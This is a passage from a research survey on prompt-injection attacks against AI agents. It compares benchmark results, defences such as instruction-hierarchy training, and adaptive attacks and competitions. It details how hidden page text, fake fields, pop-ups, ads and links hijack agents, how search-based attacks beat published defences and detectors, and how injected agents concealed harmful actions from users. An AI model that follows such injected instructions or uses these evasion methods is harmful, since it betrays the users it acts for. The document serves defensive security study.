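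Google later tried inserting a special token into emails after every eight characters, along with a warning. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, which made the model less likely to treat them as instructions. This protection is less dependable than having a model that can identify untrusted text.

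The second defence was to have GPT-4o paraphrase all untrusted text before the agent read it. This lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of about seven tasks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) examined paraphrasing, among other defences, against jailbreaking prompts produced by optimisation programs. Such prompts often depend on an exact, odd sequence of tokens, which rewording destroys. The captions in the web tests instead make plain claims, such as that an item is the cheapest on the page, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker can also look for text that becomes a working attack once paraphrased.

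The third defence worked much better. The software showed GPT-4o each image on its own, asked for a description, and replaced the existing caption if the two disagreed. Captioner attacks then almost never succeeded, because an image altered to fool the captioner rarely fools GPT-4o. But every image needs its own call to the model, which meant more than ten extra calls on most of the test pages. For GPT-4o, removing the captioner would have blocked this attack without those calls and with almost no loss in completed tasks.

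Checking each image also leaves the agent open to a different attack. The CLIP attack, which alters a photo to mislead closed models directly, made GPT-4o write a false description in 38% of tasks. Since the check relies on those descriptions, Wu and colleagues take 38% as an upper bound on the attack's success rate against this defence. They reused the figure from an earlier test and did not attack the defended agent. The actual rate would probably be lower, since in the earlier test the attack reached its goal only half as often as it produced a false description.

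The bound applies only to this version of the CLIP attack, and a better one could mislead GPT-4o more often. It also assumes that an altered photo can do harm only through its description, but in 10% of tasks the same kind of photo misled a GPT-4o agent that used no captions.

### Instruction-hierarchy training

Developers can also train a model to treat text differently depending on its source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second and tool outputs, including web pages, last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

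They teach this with two kinds of example. When instructions are compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, place the pieces at different ranks, and train the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflict, they train the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For web browsing, they treat every instruction on a page as conflicting. They train a second model to write injections into search results, rewarding it for each one that succeeds, and train the first model to give the answer it would have given without the injection.

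Wallace and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a similar model trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved by up to 63% on their tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had excluded from training, including injections through tools other than a browser. Training worked far better than describing the hierarchy in the developer's instructions, which is consistent with the warnings failing in the web tests. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. The training covered only text, and the researchers expected strong attacks to keep working.

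Wu and colleagues call this training only their "best guess" for why GPT-4o resisted the captioner attack so much better than GPT-4V. They had to guess because OpenAI had not published how it trained either model, and the two differ in many other ways. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI's July announcement of a smaller model, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), described that model as the first to apply the instruction hierarchy in the version offered to developers. OpenAI may have used related training on GPT-4o earlier, but if the announcement is accurate, the full method can't explain the gap.

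The handwritten text attacks that Wang and colleagues reran worked less often on GPT-4o mini than on GPT-4o, which is consistent with the training being useful. But a smaller model may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions because it is less capable.

More recent work at OpenAI gives a cleaner comparison, because it measures the same model before and after training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a rule about sets of acceptable responses:

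Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the highest. Each rank narrows the set of allowed responses unless that would leave none. If a user asks for a mouse under $20 and a page tells the agent to buy only the $45 one, no response satisfies both, so the agent ignores the page's instruction.

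Taken literally, the rule doesn't cover every hijack. An agent can upvote a post and still buy a cheap mouse, so the rule would allow an instruction on a page to do both unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that revised its messages based on whether they worked. After training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of tests on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still succeeded. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

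### Whether more computation makes agents easier to attack

Wu and colleagues conclude that methods that use more computation while the agent is running, such as reflection and tree search, reduce robustness in the worst case. The worst case requires the attacker's content to reach both the policy model and the checker. If both read the page through the same captioner, one altered photo reaches both, and users should expect the worst case. If the checker looks at the images without captions, the captioner attack will rarely affect it, so the attacker needs a second method.

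Letting a single model reason for longer is another way to use extra computation, and it often helps. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on questions paired with a web page that contained the answer and several injected instructions to output a particular word instead. As the models reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. A version of o1 that could read images also classified adversarially altered pictures more accurately when it reasoned for longer, with almost the same limit on the alterations as in the Carnegie Mellon tests. These tests were easier than a shopping task because the right answer was unambiguous and the model didn't have to act on a site.

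But the same researchers found that more reasoning didn't help where the rules were ambiguous, and that an attacker could sometimes get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a Princeton University group led by a different Wu, found a similar benefit in open-weight models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, they measured how often a model ignored an irrelevant instruction inside a document. QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% of the time when the limit was 16,000. They attribute the improvement mainly to a warning in the prompt not to follow instructions in the data. A similar warning had not helped GPT-4o in the web tests, so a model may need room to reason before it can apply one.

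However, longer reasoning also gives an attacker's instruction more chances to appear in the reasoning. Even if the chance is small for each token, it adds up as the reasoning gets longer, just as it does over repeated attacks. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues judged only the reasoning, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range of limits. An instruction that appears there does no direct harm if the model rejects it before acting. It matters more for agents that call tools while they are still reasoning, because they can take a harmful step before reaching a final answer, as the researchers demonstrated.

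The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) shows that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked data increases the gain. Developers who skip that training should therefore expect less protection from longer reasoning.

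## 2024 and 2025: why other tests reported such different rates

In one 2025 test, an agent built on GPT-4o clicked a hostile advertisement in 94% of tasks, while in another, a GPT-4o agent finished the attacker's job in 3.6% of cases. Both tests used VisualWebArena's copies of websites and showed the agents pages in a similar form, as screenshots with every clickable element numbered. The gap comes mostly from differences in where the attack appeared, what the attacker wanted and knew, and whether the testers counted a click or a finished job as success.

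### How the tests worked

Two groups tested agents that use tools but not a browser. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. The researchers assume the agent has already fetched the review, show it the text and check which tool it calls next. Stealing private data takes the agent two steps, and GPT-4 makes up the data that the first step returns.

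*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated whole accounts for office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. An account's contents change as the agent acts, and the agent must plan its own steps for each of 97 user tasks. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals produced 629 cases, and a script inspects the account after each run.

Two more groups altered web pages saved from real websites. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, added a false form field to make the agent type personal data into it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *AdvAgent* (first called AdvWeb), hid text in a page's code to change what the agent entered in a real field, such as the name of a stock to buy. Both groups tested an agent program called SeeAct, scored one action at a time, and assumed that the attacker was a dishonest developer of the site or the author of a contaminated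 software library.

In other tests, the attacker only tried to get the agent to click. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to the agent's screen in VisualWebArena and in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdInject*, used the same two environments but limited the attacker to an advertisement made of text, images and a link.

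The attackers in WASP had more ambitious goals, such as deleting a project, changing the email address on an account or sending an access token to an outside server. Evtimov and colleagues combined 21 such goals with two easy user tasks per site and two ways of writing the injection, which made 84 cases.

Two benchmarks from 2025 test agents that operate a whole computer. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines OSWorld's desktop with isolated web platforms, so that an attack can involve both, and uses scripts to check whether the harm occurred. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 tasks, built on OSWorld, that cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. A third-party summary of *OS-Harm* gives a compliance rate of 20% for basic prompt injections. It also gives an unsafe rate of up to 70% for harmful instructions, but that figure does not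 measure hijacking.

The table compares the other seven tests.

| Test | Environment | Models | What the attacker controls and knows | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, InjecAgent | Simulated tool replies | GPT-4 (2023) | Part of one reply | The agent calls the harmful tool, or takes data and sends it | 23.6%, or 47.0% with more forceful wording |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, AgentDojo | Simulated accounts | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Text the task leads the agent to read; names of user and model | The attacker's goal is complete | 47.7% |
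| Liao and colleagues, EIA | Single steps on saved pages | GPT-4V (2023) | The page's code, but not the user's request | The agent types the data into the false field | Up to 70% for one item, 16% for the whole request |
| Xu and colleagues, AdvAgent | Single steps on saved pages | GPT-4V (2023), Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | The page's code; the field the agent will use | The agent enters the attacker's value | 97.5% and 99.8% |
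| Zhang and colleagues, pop-ups | OSWorld and VisualWebArena | Five models from 2024 | Pop-ups on the screen; the user's request | Share of steps with a click on the pop-up | 86% on average |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, AdInject | VisualWebArena | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | One advertisement, but not the user's request | The agent clicks the advertisement | 31% to 94% |
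| Evtimov and colleagues, WASP | Working copies of GitLab and a forum | GPT-4o, o1 and others (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | One issue or post; the user's request | The agent starts on the attacker's task, or finishes it | 17% to 86% started, 0% to 17% finished |

### Whether the agent sees the attack

All seven tests made it very likely that the agent would encounter the attack. Zhan and colleagues put the attacker's text directly into the agent's input, and Evtimov and colleagues sent the agent to the page that contained it. Zhang and colleagues displayed a pop-up at every step where the screen had room. The reported rates therefore mostly don't account for the chance that an agent would never encounter a real attacker's content.

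The attack's success rate depended heavily on its position on the page. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a copy of the real form field captured the user's data in 70% of steps when it was just above the original, and in 4% when it was at the bottom of the page. The average for GPT-4V across all positions and all three ways of building the false field was about 42%, so the published "up to 70%" applies to an attacker who has found the best position.

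Xu and colleagues normally put their hidden text just after the field the agent was about to use. When they moved successful attacks in front of the field, 71% still worked overall, but only 26% did on finance sites. In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool's reply were the most effective, succeeding up to 70% of the time. The rate reached 92% in the Slack tasks, which the researchers attribute to the attacker controlling a large share of the tool output there.

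An agent may also read only part of a page. SeeAct first decides what to do from a screenshot, then reads the page's code to find the right element. Liao and colleagues at first made their false fields invisible, so the fields could affect only the second stage. These fields could steal an email address the agent already intended to type, but they never got it to type out the user's whole request. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, the success rate of that second attack rose from zero to 16% in the best position.

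### How close the attacker's goal is to the user's

The two highest rates for altered pages come from attacks that barely change the agent's task. In EIA, the user wants the agent to enter an email address, and the attacker only needs the agent to enter it in a different field. GPT-4V carried out the correct step in 78% of cases without an attack, so EIA's 70% success rate is close to the most such an attack could achieve. In AdvAgent, the attack changes only the value the agent enters, not the field or the type of action.

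This closeness also makes the 70% weaker evidence about agents. Evtimov and colleagues' objection to tests in which the attacker owns the whole page applies here. Liao and colleagues accept that ordinary web attacks can also steal individual items of data, but argue that their method can steal the full request as well, which the user gives to the agent and never types on the page. By that argument, the 16% is the better measure of the new danger.

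Goals further from the user's task were harder to achieve. One attacker in AgentDojo wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one but never both. Attacks also rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that relies on the attack needing different tools from the user's task. The agent chose the tools it would need before reading any outside text, and could not use any others. An agent that only has to summarise emails, for example, could not send one. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The defence could not help in 17% of the cases, because the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. It also fails if the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs.

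### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues' 86% average assumes an attacker who knows the user's request, because they normally gave the attacker a summary of it to print on the pop-up. With that summary, GPT-4o clicked the pop-up in 62.1% of steps on VisualWebArena. The rate fell to 8.0% when the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, and to 1.1% when the pop-up showed a generic virus warning. On OSWorld, guessing lowered the rate less, from 93.3% to 53.9%, for a GPT-4 Turbo agent that used only screenshots.

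The advertisements in AdInject did much better than the pop-ups when the attacker didn't know the user's request. GPT-4o clicked them in 73 to 94% of tasks on VisualWebArena, depending on how it received the page. They were worded as if they were blocking the content and had a button to close them, which gave the agent a reason to click regardless of the task. An attacker may therefore not need to know the request if the excuse for clicking fits any request. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the pop-up study counted individual steps and AdInject counted tasks.

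Using a wrong name in an attack message can make it less effective than using no name. In AgentDojo, a message that addressed neither the user nor the model by name succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using the correct names raised this to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong lowered it to about 23%.

Attackers can also improve their attacks through trial and error. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten hidden texts for each of 240 training tasks and tested them on the agent. They trained a small open-weight model to imitate the texts that worked, then trained it further to favor those texts over the ones that failed. On 200 new tasks, the model's texts succeeded against GPT-4V 69.5% of the time after the first stage of training and 97.5% after the second. Handwritten text adapted from an earlier attack succeeded 45.4% of the time against the same agent.

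That gain depended on access to the target. Xu and colleagues took 100 attacks that had worked on the GPT-4V agent and tried them on one that used Gemini 1.5. Only 18% worked, most of them on medical sites. When they trained the attacker on Gemini's responses, the success rate was 99.8%. The attack is still black-box, but it requires many trial runs with the same kind of agent. Huang and colleagues contrast this approach with WASP and RedTeamCUA, whose testers set their attacks before the run.

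The success rate of even a fixed attack can depend heavily on its wording. Zhan and colleagues placed one forceful sentence before every injected instruction, which raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0%. The same sentence lowered the rate on Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. On a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools, the rate barely changed, from 6.6% to 7.1%. These rates exclude replies that the researchers could not classify, such as those in the wrong format.

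### Clicks, steps and finished goals

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, clicking a pop-up had no effect, and the next screen could show another one. A single run in which the agent kept clicking could therefore add many clicks to the total. Whether the agent clicks at all during a task matters more to a user, since one click can be enough to open a malicious site.

Success rates per step and per task can differ widely. In one test, researchers reminded a GPT-4 Turbo agent at every step to ignore pop-ups, then slightly reworded the attack. The agent clicked a pop-up in 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks. The two rates are similar when attacks succeed at almost every step, but when attacks succeed less often, the per-step rate can make an agent look much safer than it is.

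AdInject also follows the attack only as far as the click. On VisualWebArena, a GPT-4o agent that received both text and screenshots completed 44.9% of its tasks without the advertisement and 45.8% with it. It usually clicked the advertisement and then continued its task. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the click is the critical step because the attacker controls everything on the page it opens and can mislead the agent more easily there. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many agents would go on to leak data or install malware.

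In InjecAgent, GPT-4 followed the instruction to fetch private data in 32.7% of the data-theft cases, and once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time. This second step was easy because it took a single call to an email tool. On a working website, an agent might have to find the right menu, fill in a form and save the result, and agents in the WASP tests often failed at that.

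### WASP: how many agents started and how many finished

Evtimov and colleagues used a different judge for each of their two rates. They used GPT-4o to judge from the agent's reasoning and actions whether an attack had diverted the agent. A script then checked the final state of the site to determine whether the attacker had succeeded.

In one successful attack, the user asked a GPT-4o agent to upvote a forum post. The post claimed that the upvote function had moved and gave a link. The agent followed the link to the account settings, replaced the user's email address with the attacker's and saved the change. In a failed attack, a similar trick sent the agent to the profile settings of a GitLab account. The agent then returned to the user's request to comment on an issue but could no longer identify which issue, so both the attack and the user's task failed.

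The table gives the results without an added warning. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that every agent that finished the attacker's task also counted as diverted.

| Agent | Started | Finished | Share of started attacks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, reading text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, reading text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
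| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| o1, reading text, first set-up | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| o1, reading text, second set-up | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% |

The two o1 set-ups differ only in whether the agent's tools were described in a system message or a developer message. With 84 cases, there were between one and 14 finished attacks per agent, so the differences among the first five agents mean little. The gap between those agents and o1 is much larger.

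Which attack appears stronger can depend on which of the two rates is used. Evtimov and colleagues wrote each injection in two forms, one stating the attacker's goal openly on the page and the other hiding it in the address of a link. In the first o1 set-up, the links diverted the agent in 97.6% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 9.5%. The open instructions diverted it in 73.8% of cases and achieved the goal in 23.8%.

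Against GPT-4o, the links were more successful than the open instructions on both measures, and the open instructions never achieved the attacker's goal. The software around GPT-4o kept no record of earlier pages, so an instruction disappeared from the model's input when the agent left the page. A link carried the instruction along in the web address. This probably explains why attacks on GPT-4o required the link, while attacks on o1, whose software kept a few earlier pages, did not.

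Here too, attacks worked more often when the attacker knew the user's request. When the injection could not mention the request, the share of cases in which it diverted the agent fell from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o and from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this comparison, both agents' standing instructions included a warning about injections.

The warning roughly halved the share of attacks that diverted GPT-4o, from 42.9% to 22.6% with screenshots. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share fell only from 53.6% to 50.0%. A similar warning had no effect in the Carnegie Mellon tests, where the attack was often a false description. WASP's injections are explicit commands, which are easier for a model to recognise after a warning.

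Later papers don't always report both rates. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for attack success rates "between 16% and 86%" but leaves out the rates for completed attacks. A reader could easily conclude that attackers achieved their goals five times as often as they did.

### Whether lack of skill protected the agents

Evtimov and colleagues' idea of "security by incompetence" implies a prediction, that better agents will finish more of the attacks they start. The rate of finished attacks is a product:

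share finished = share diverted × share of diverted agents that finish

For the first o1 set-up, this is 0.857 × 0.194, or about 0.167. The prediction concerns the second factor, which greater skill should raise unless a more capable agent also notices partway through that something is wrong.

Other tests from the period support the idea. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were generally easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. Liao and colleagues compared GPT-4V with two open-weight models. GPT-4V completed 78% of steps correctly without an attack, and the best attack on it had a 70% success rate. The corresponding figures were 55% and 49% for one open-weight model, and 10% and 16% for the other. The GPT-4 results in InjecAgent also fit, since the model completed almost every theft it began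 when the second step needed little skill.

The comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it first appears. On ordinary tasks from the same two sites, o1 completed 21% and the text-reading GPT-4o agent 19%, a difference that can hardly explain why o1 finished 14 attacks and GPT-4o finished one. The two agents also ran on different software, and o1's memory of earlier pages would have helped it keep track of the attacker's instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 2% of the ordinary tasks, partly because it had to operate a whole desktop and log in by itself, yet it finished more attacks than GPT-4o. *Harness Matters* (2026), a later study of the software around the model, criticises earlier research for findings that are often tied to specific agents.

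GPT-4o mini, running in the same kind of software as o1, is the clearest case of incompetence in WASP. Attacks diverted it in 53.6% of cases, but it never completed the attacker's task. It also completed the user's own task in only 29.8% of cases, although the researchers had chosen easy tasks.

An agent's skill doesn't determine the first factor, the share of attacks that divert it. In AgentDojo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o and offered a better balance between usefulness and resistance to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents less than 25% of the time, so that group can't include GPT-4o, whose rate was 47.7%. If a later agent started only 2% of attacks and finished 90% of those, attackers would succeed 1.8% of the time, far less often than against o1. The WASP results give developers a reason not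 to rely on agents being too unskilled to finish an attack, but they don't imply that success rates must rise as agents improve.

### The same tests on later models

These rates are now out of date. The newest closed model in the table of seven tests is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and several of the highest rates are for GPT-4V, from 2023.

CAISI retested AgentDojo in 2025 with stronger attacks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on its four kinds of account. The benchmark has grown from 629 combinations of user task and attack to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). A newer model's average may therefore cover different cases from the 47.7% for GPT-4o.

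Researchers have had to change WASP more. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on restricting what browser agents may do, argues that WASP's fixed attacks no longer test defences hard enough, because newer models resist them better. To test their own defence, the researchers replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, as if every hijack had succeeded. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* kept 12 of the attacker's goals but strengthened the attacks. The researchers made the agent read the issue, replaced a conspicuous title with ones that matched the content, and disguised most of the injections as notes from the user. A low attack success rate on the original WASP would therefore be weak evidence that a current agent can resist a better attack.

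No one is known to have rerun EIA, AdvAgent, AdInject or the pop-up study on the frontier models of late 2026. Their rates measure how often attacks succeeded against agents of 2024 and early 2025 under conditions that favored the attacker, and can't serve as estimates for the agents people use now.

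## 2025: attackers who adapt and public attack competitions

Most of the tests described so far used fixed attacks, so they didn't measure how the same agents would cope with new ones. In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, wrote new attacks for a model that had done well on AgentDojo, and the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. Later that year, other researchers broke a dozen published defences in a similar way, and organisers of public competitions began paying people to attack agents built on the newest models.

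### The retest of AgentDojo

CAISI tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. It was one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, and it resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did. CAISI's staff worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to develop new attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office account. They then measured how often the attacks succeeded on other tasks from the same account. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%.

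The attackers hadn't seen the test tasks, so the 81% doesn't depend on tailoring the text to one user's request. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack accounts, although the team had developed them only for the office account. A real attacker may therefore need to know little about the account an agent is using.

CAISI also gave the attacker more damaging goals than those in AgentDojo, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI's 57% average for single attempts covers five goals that differ greatly in importance. One was to send a harmless email. Another, running a malicious script, succeeded often and could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

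The rise from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts came from repeating the same attacks unchanged. A model's output varies from run to run, so content that fails once may work the next time an agent reads it. An attacker who also revised the text after each failure might have succeeded in some of the remaining 20% of cases.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether published defences would survive attackers who adapt to them. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after replaying known attacks or running a general-purpose attack program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues assumed, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing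 power.

They chose 12 defences of four kinds:

- **Changes to the prompt.** Besides Spotlighting, these were Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO, which adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate classifier to block suspicious text.
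- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, an injection probably caused them.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Data Sentinel were tested without an agent. The other eight defences were tested on AgentDojo.

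The attackers all worked in a loop, proposing some text, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write new ones. One program used gradients. Another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for text that got past the defence. A third had one language model rewrite earlier attempts and a second rate each new version from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries at each scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

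Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected the model to the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The table shows AgentDojo results for two closed models. "Fixed" is the success rate of one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and "search" is the share of scenarios in which the search program succeeded.

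| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

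MetaSecAlign is missing from the table because it is itself a model, a retrained version of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Its designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search program broke it in 96% of scenarios.

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of a misleadingly low score. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search broke 75% of scenarios when the model had no defence. In the scenarios it broke, the search took a median of 58 tries to first succeed against GPT-5 Mini and 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

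Part of the rise comes from giving the search up to 800 tries, when the fixed attack gets only one template, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. But the search figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who can run a copy of the product in private and practise as often as they like.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded against the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios without any information about it and in 95% when given information about how MELON worked. The search found text that affected the agent during the user's real task but told the model to ignore the instructions when summarising.

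PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

The human attackers broke every scenario they faced. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search program attempted, people succeeded in 100% and the program in 69%. That comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and one success was enough. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best broke 75%, and two others broke fewer than the program did.

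Most of their individual attempts failed. In one office task, 0.2% of attempts against GPT-5 Mini succeeded when it had no defence, and 0.2% or 0.3% succeeded when it used Prompt Sandwiching, depending on how long it reasoned. A few other rates in the contest are listed as 0.0%. If every scenario was broken, fewer than one in 2,000 attempts succeeded in those cases. Some participants were beginners or submitted many weak attacks, so a low average is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

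Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before reading outside text, such as AgentDojo's restriction on which tools an agent may use. Most of the attacks they chose would certainly have failed against these defences. Such defences suit fewer tasks, but the results don't suggest that rewriting the injected text would defeat them.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

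Public competitions test agents against a much wider range of attackers than a single laboratory can employ. The security company Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prize money and sponsors including UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The participants got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, and got every model to commit every kind of violation they were asked to cause.

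In many of the 44 scenarios, the participant was the user and tried to jailbreak the assistant. In one, the goal was to make a clerk's assistant reveal another patient's medical records. The other scenarios involved indirect prompt injection. For example, a user asked a calendar assistant to find a weekend event, and the participant wrote one event's description to make the assistant delete everything in the user's calendar for 2025.

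Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as deleting the calendar, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. The gap suggests that developers had done more to protect models from their users than from the material that models read. However, the two kinds of attack also used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of whether an attack was direct or indirect.

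Zou and colleagues calculated the overall rate of 12.7% by dividing successes by user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts. The rate per attempt was 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The 27.1% rate is also per session, so it isn't comparable with rates per attempt from other competitions.

The researchers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. One attack was enough to break between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough to break nearly all of them on most models. The success rates of nearly 100% in the paper's conclusion refer to repeated tries with attacks that had already succeeded at least once.

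Automated judges decided whether some attacks had succeeded, and participants found ways to satisfy them without doing what the organisers intended. In one scenario, where the agent was prohibited from speaking French, a participant got it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times. Participants could appeal against a rejected attack but had no reason to appeal against a wrongly accepted one, so such errors would raise the published success rates.

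### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large competition on agents covered only indirect prompt injection. Unlike in earlier tests, a successful attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and also hide it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000, and 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models succeeded.

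Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a screen. The reported rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers used the other four in a trial round. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker has written one of the existing reviews, which tries to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that all went well.

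A participant wrote some text, saw how the agent responded and decided whether to submit the attempt for judging. A script then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In all but seven scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included whether it concealed the attack, and the attempt had to score above 7 on each. The script could not judge concealment, so the other seven scenarios did not check for it.

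Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The rate across all models was 3.2%. These are shares of all attempts. The overall rate would be 12.8% if it included only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging.

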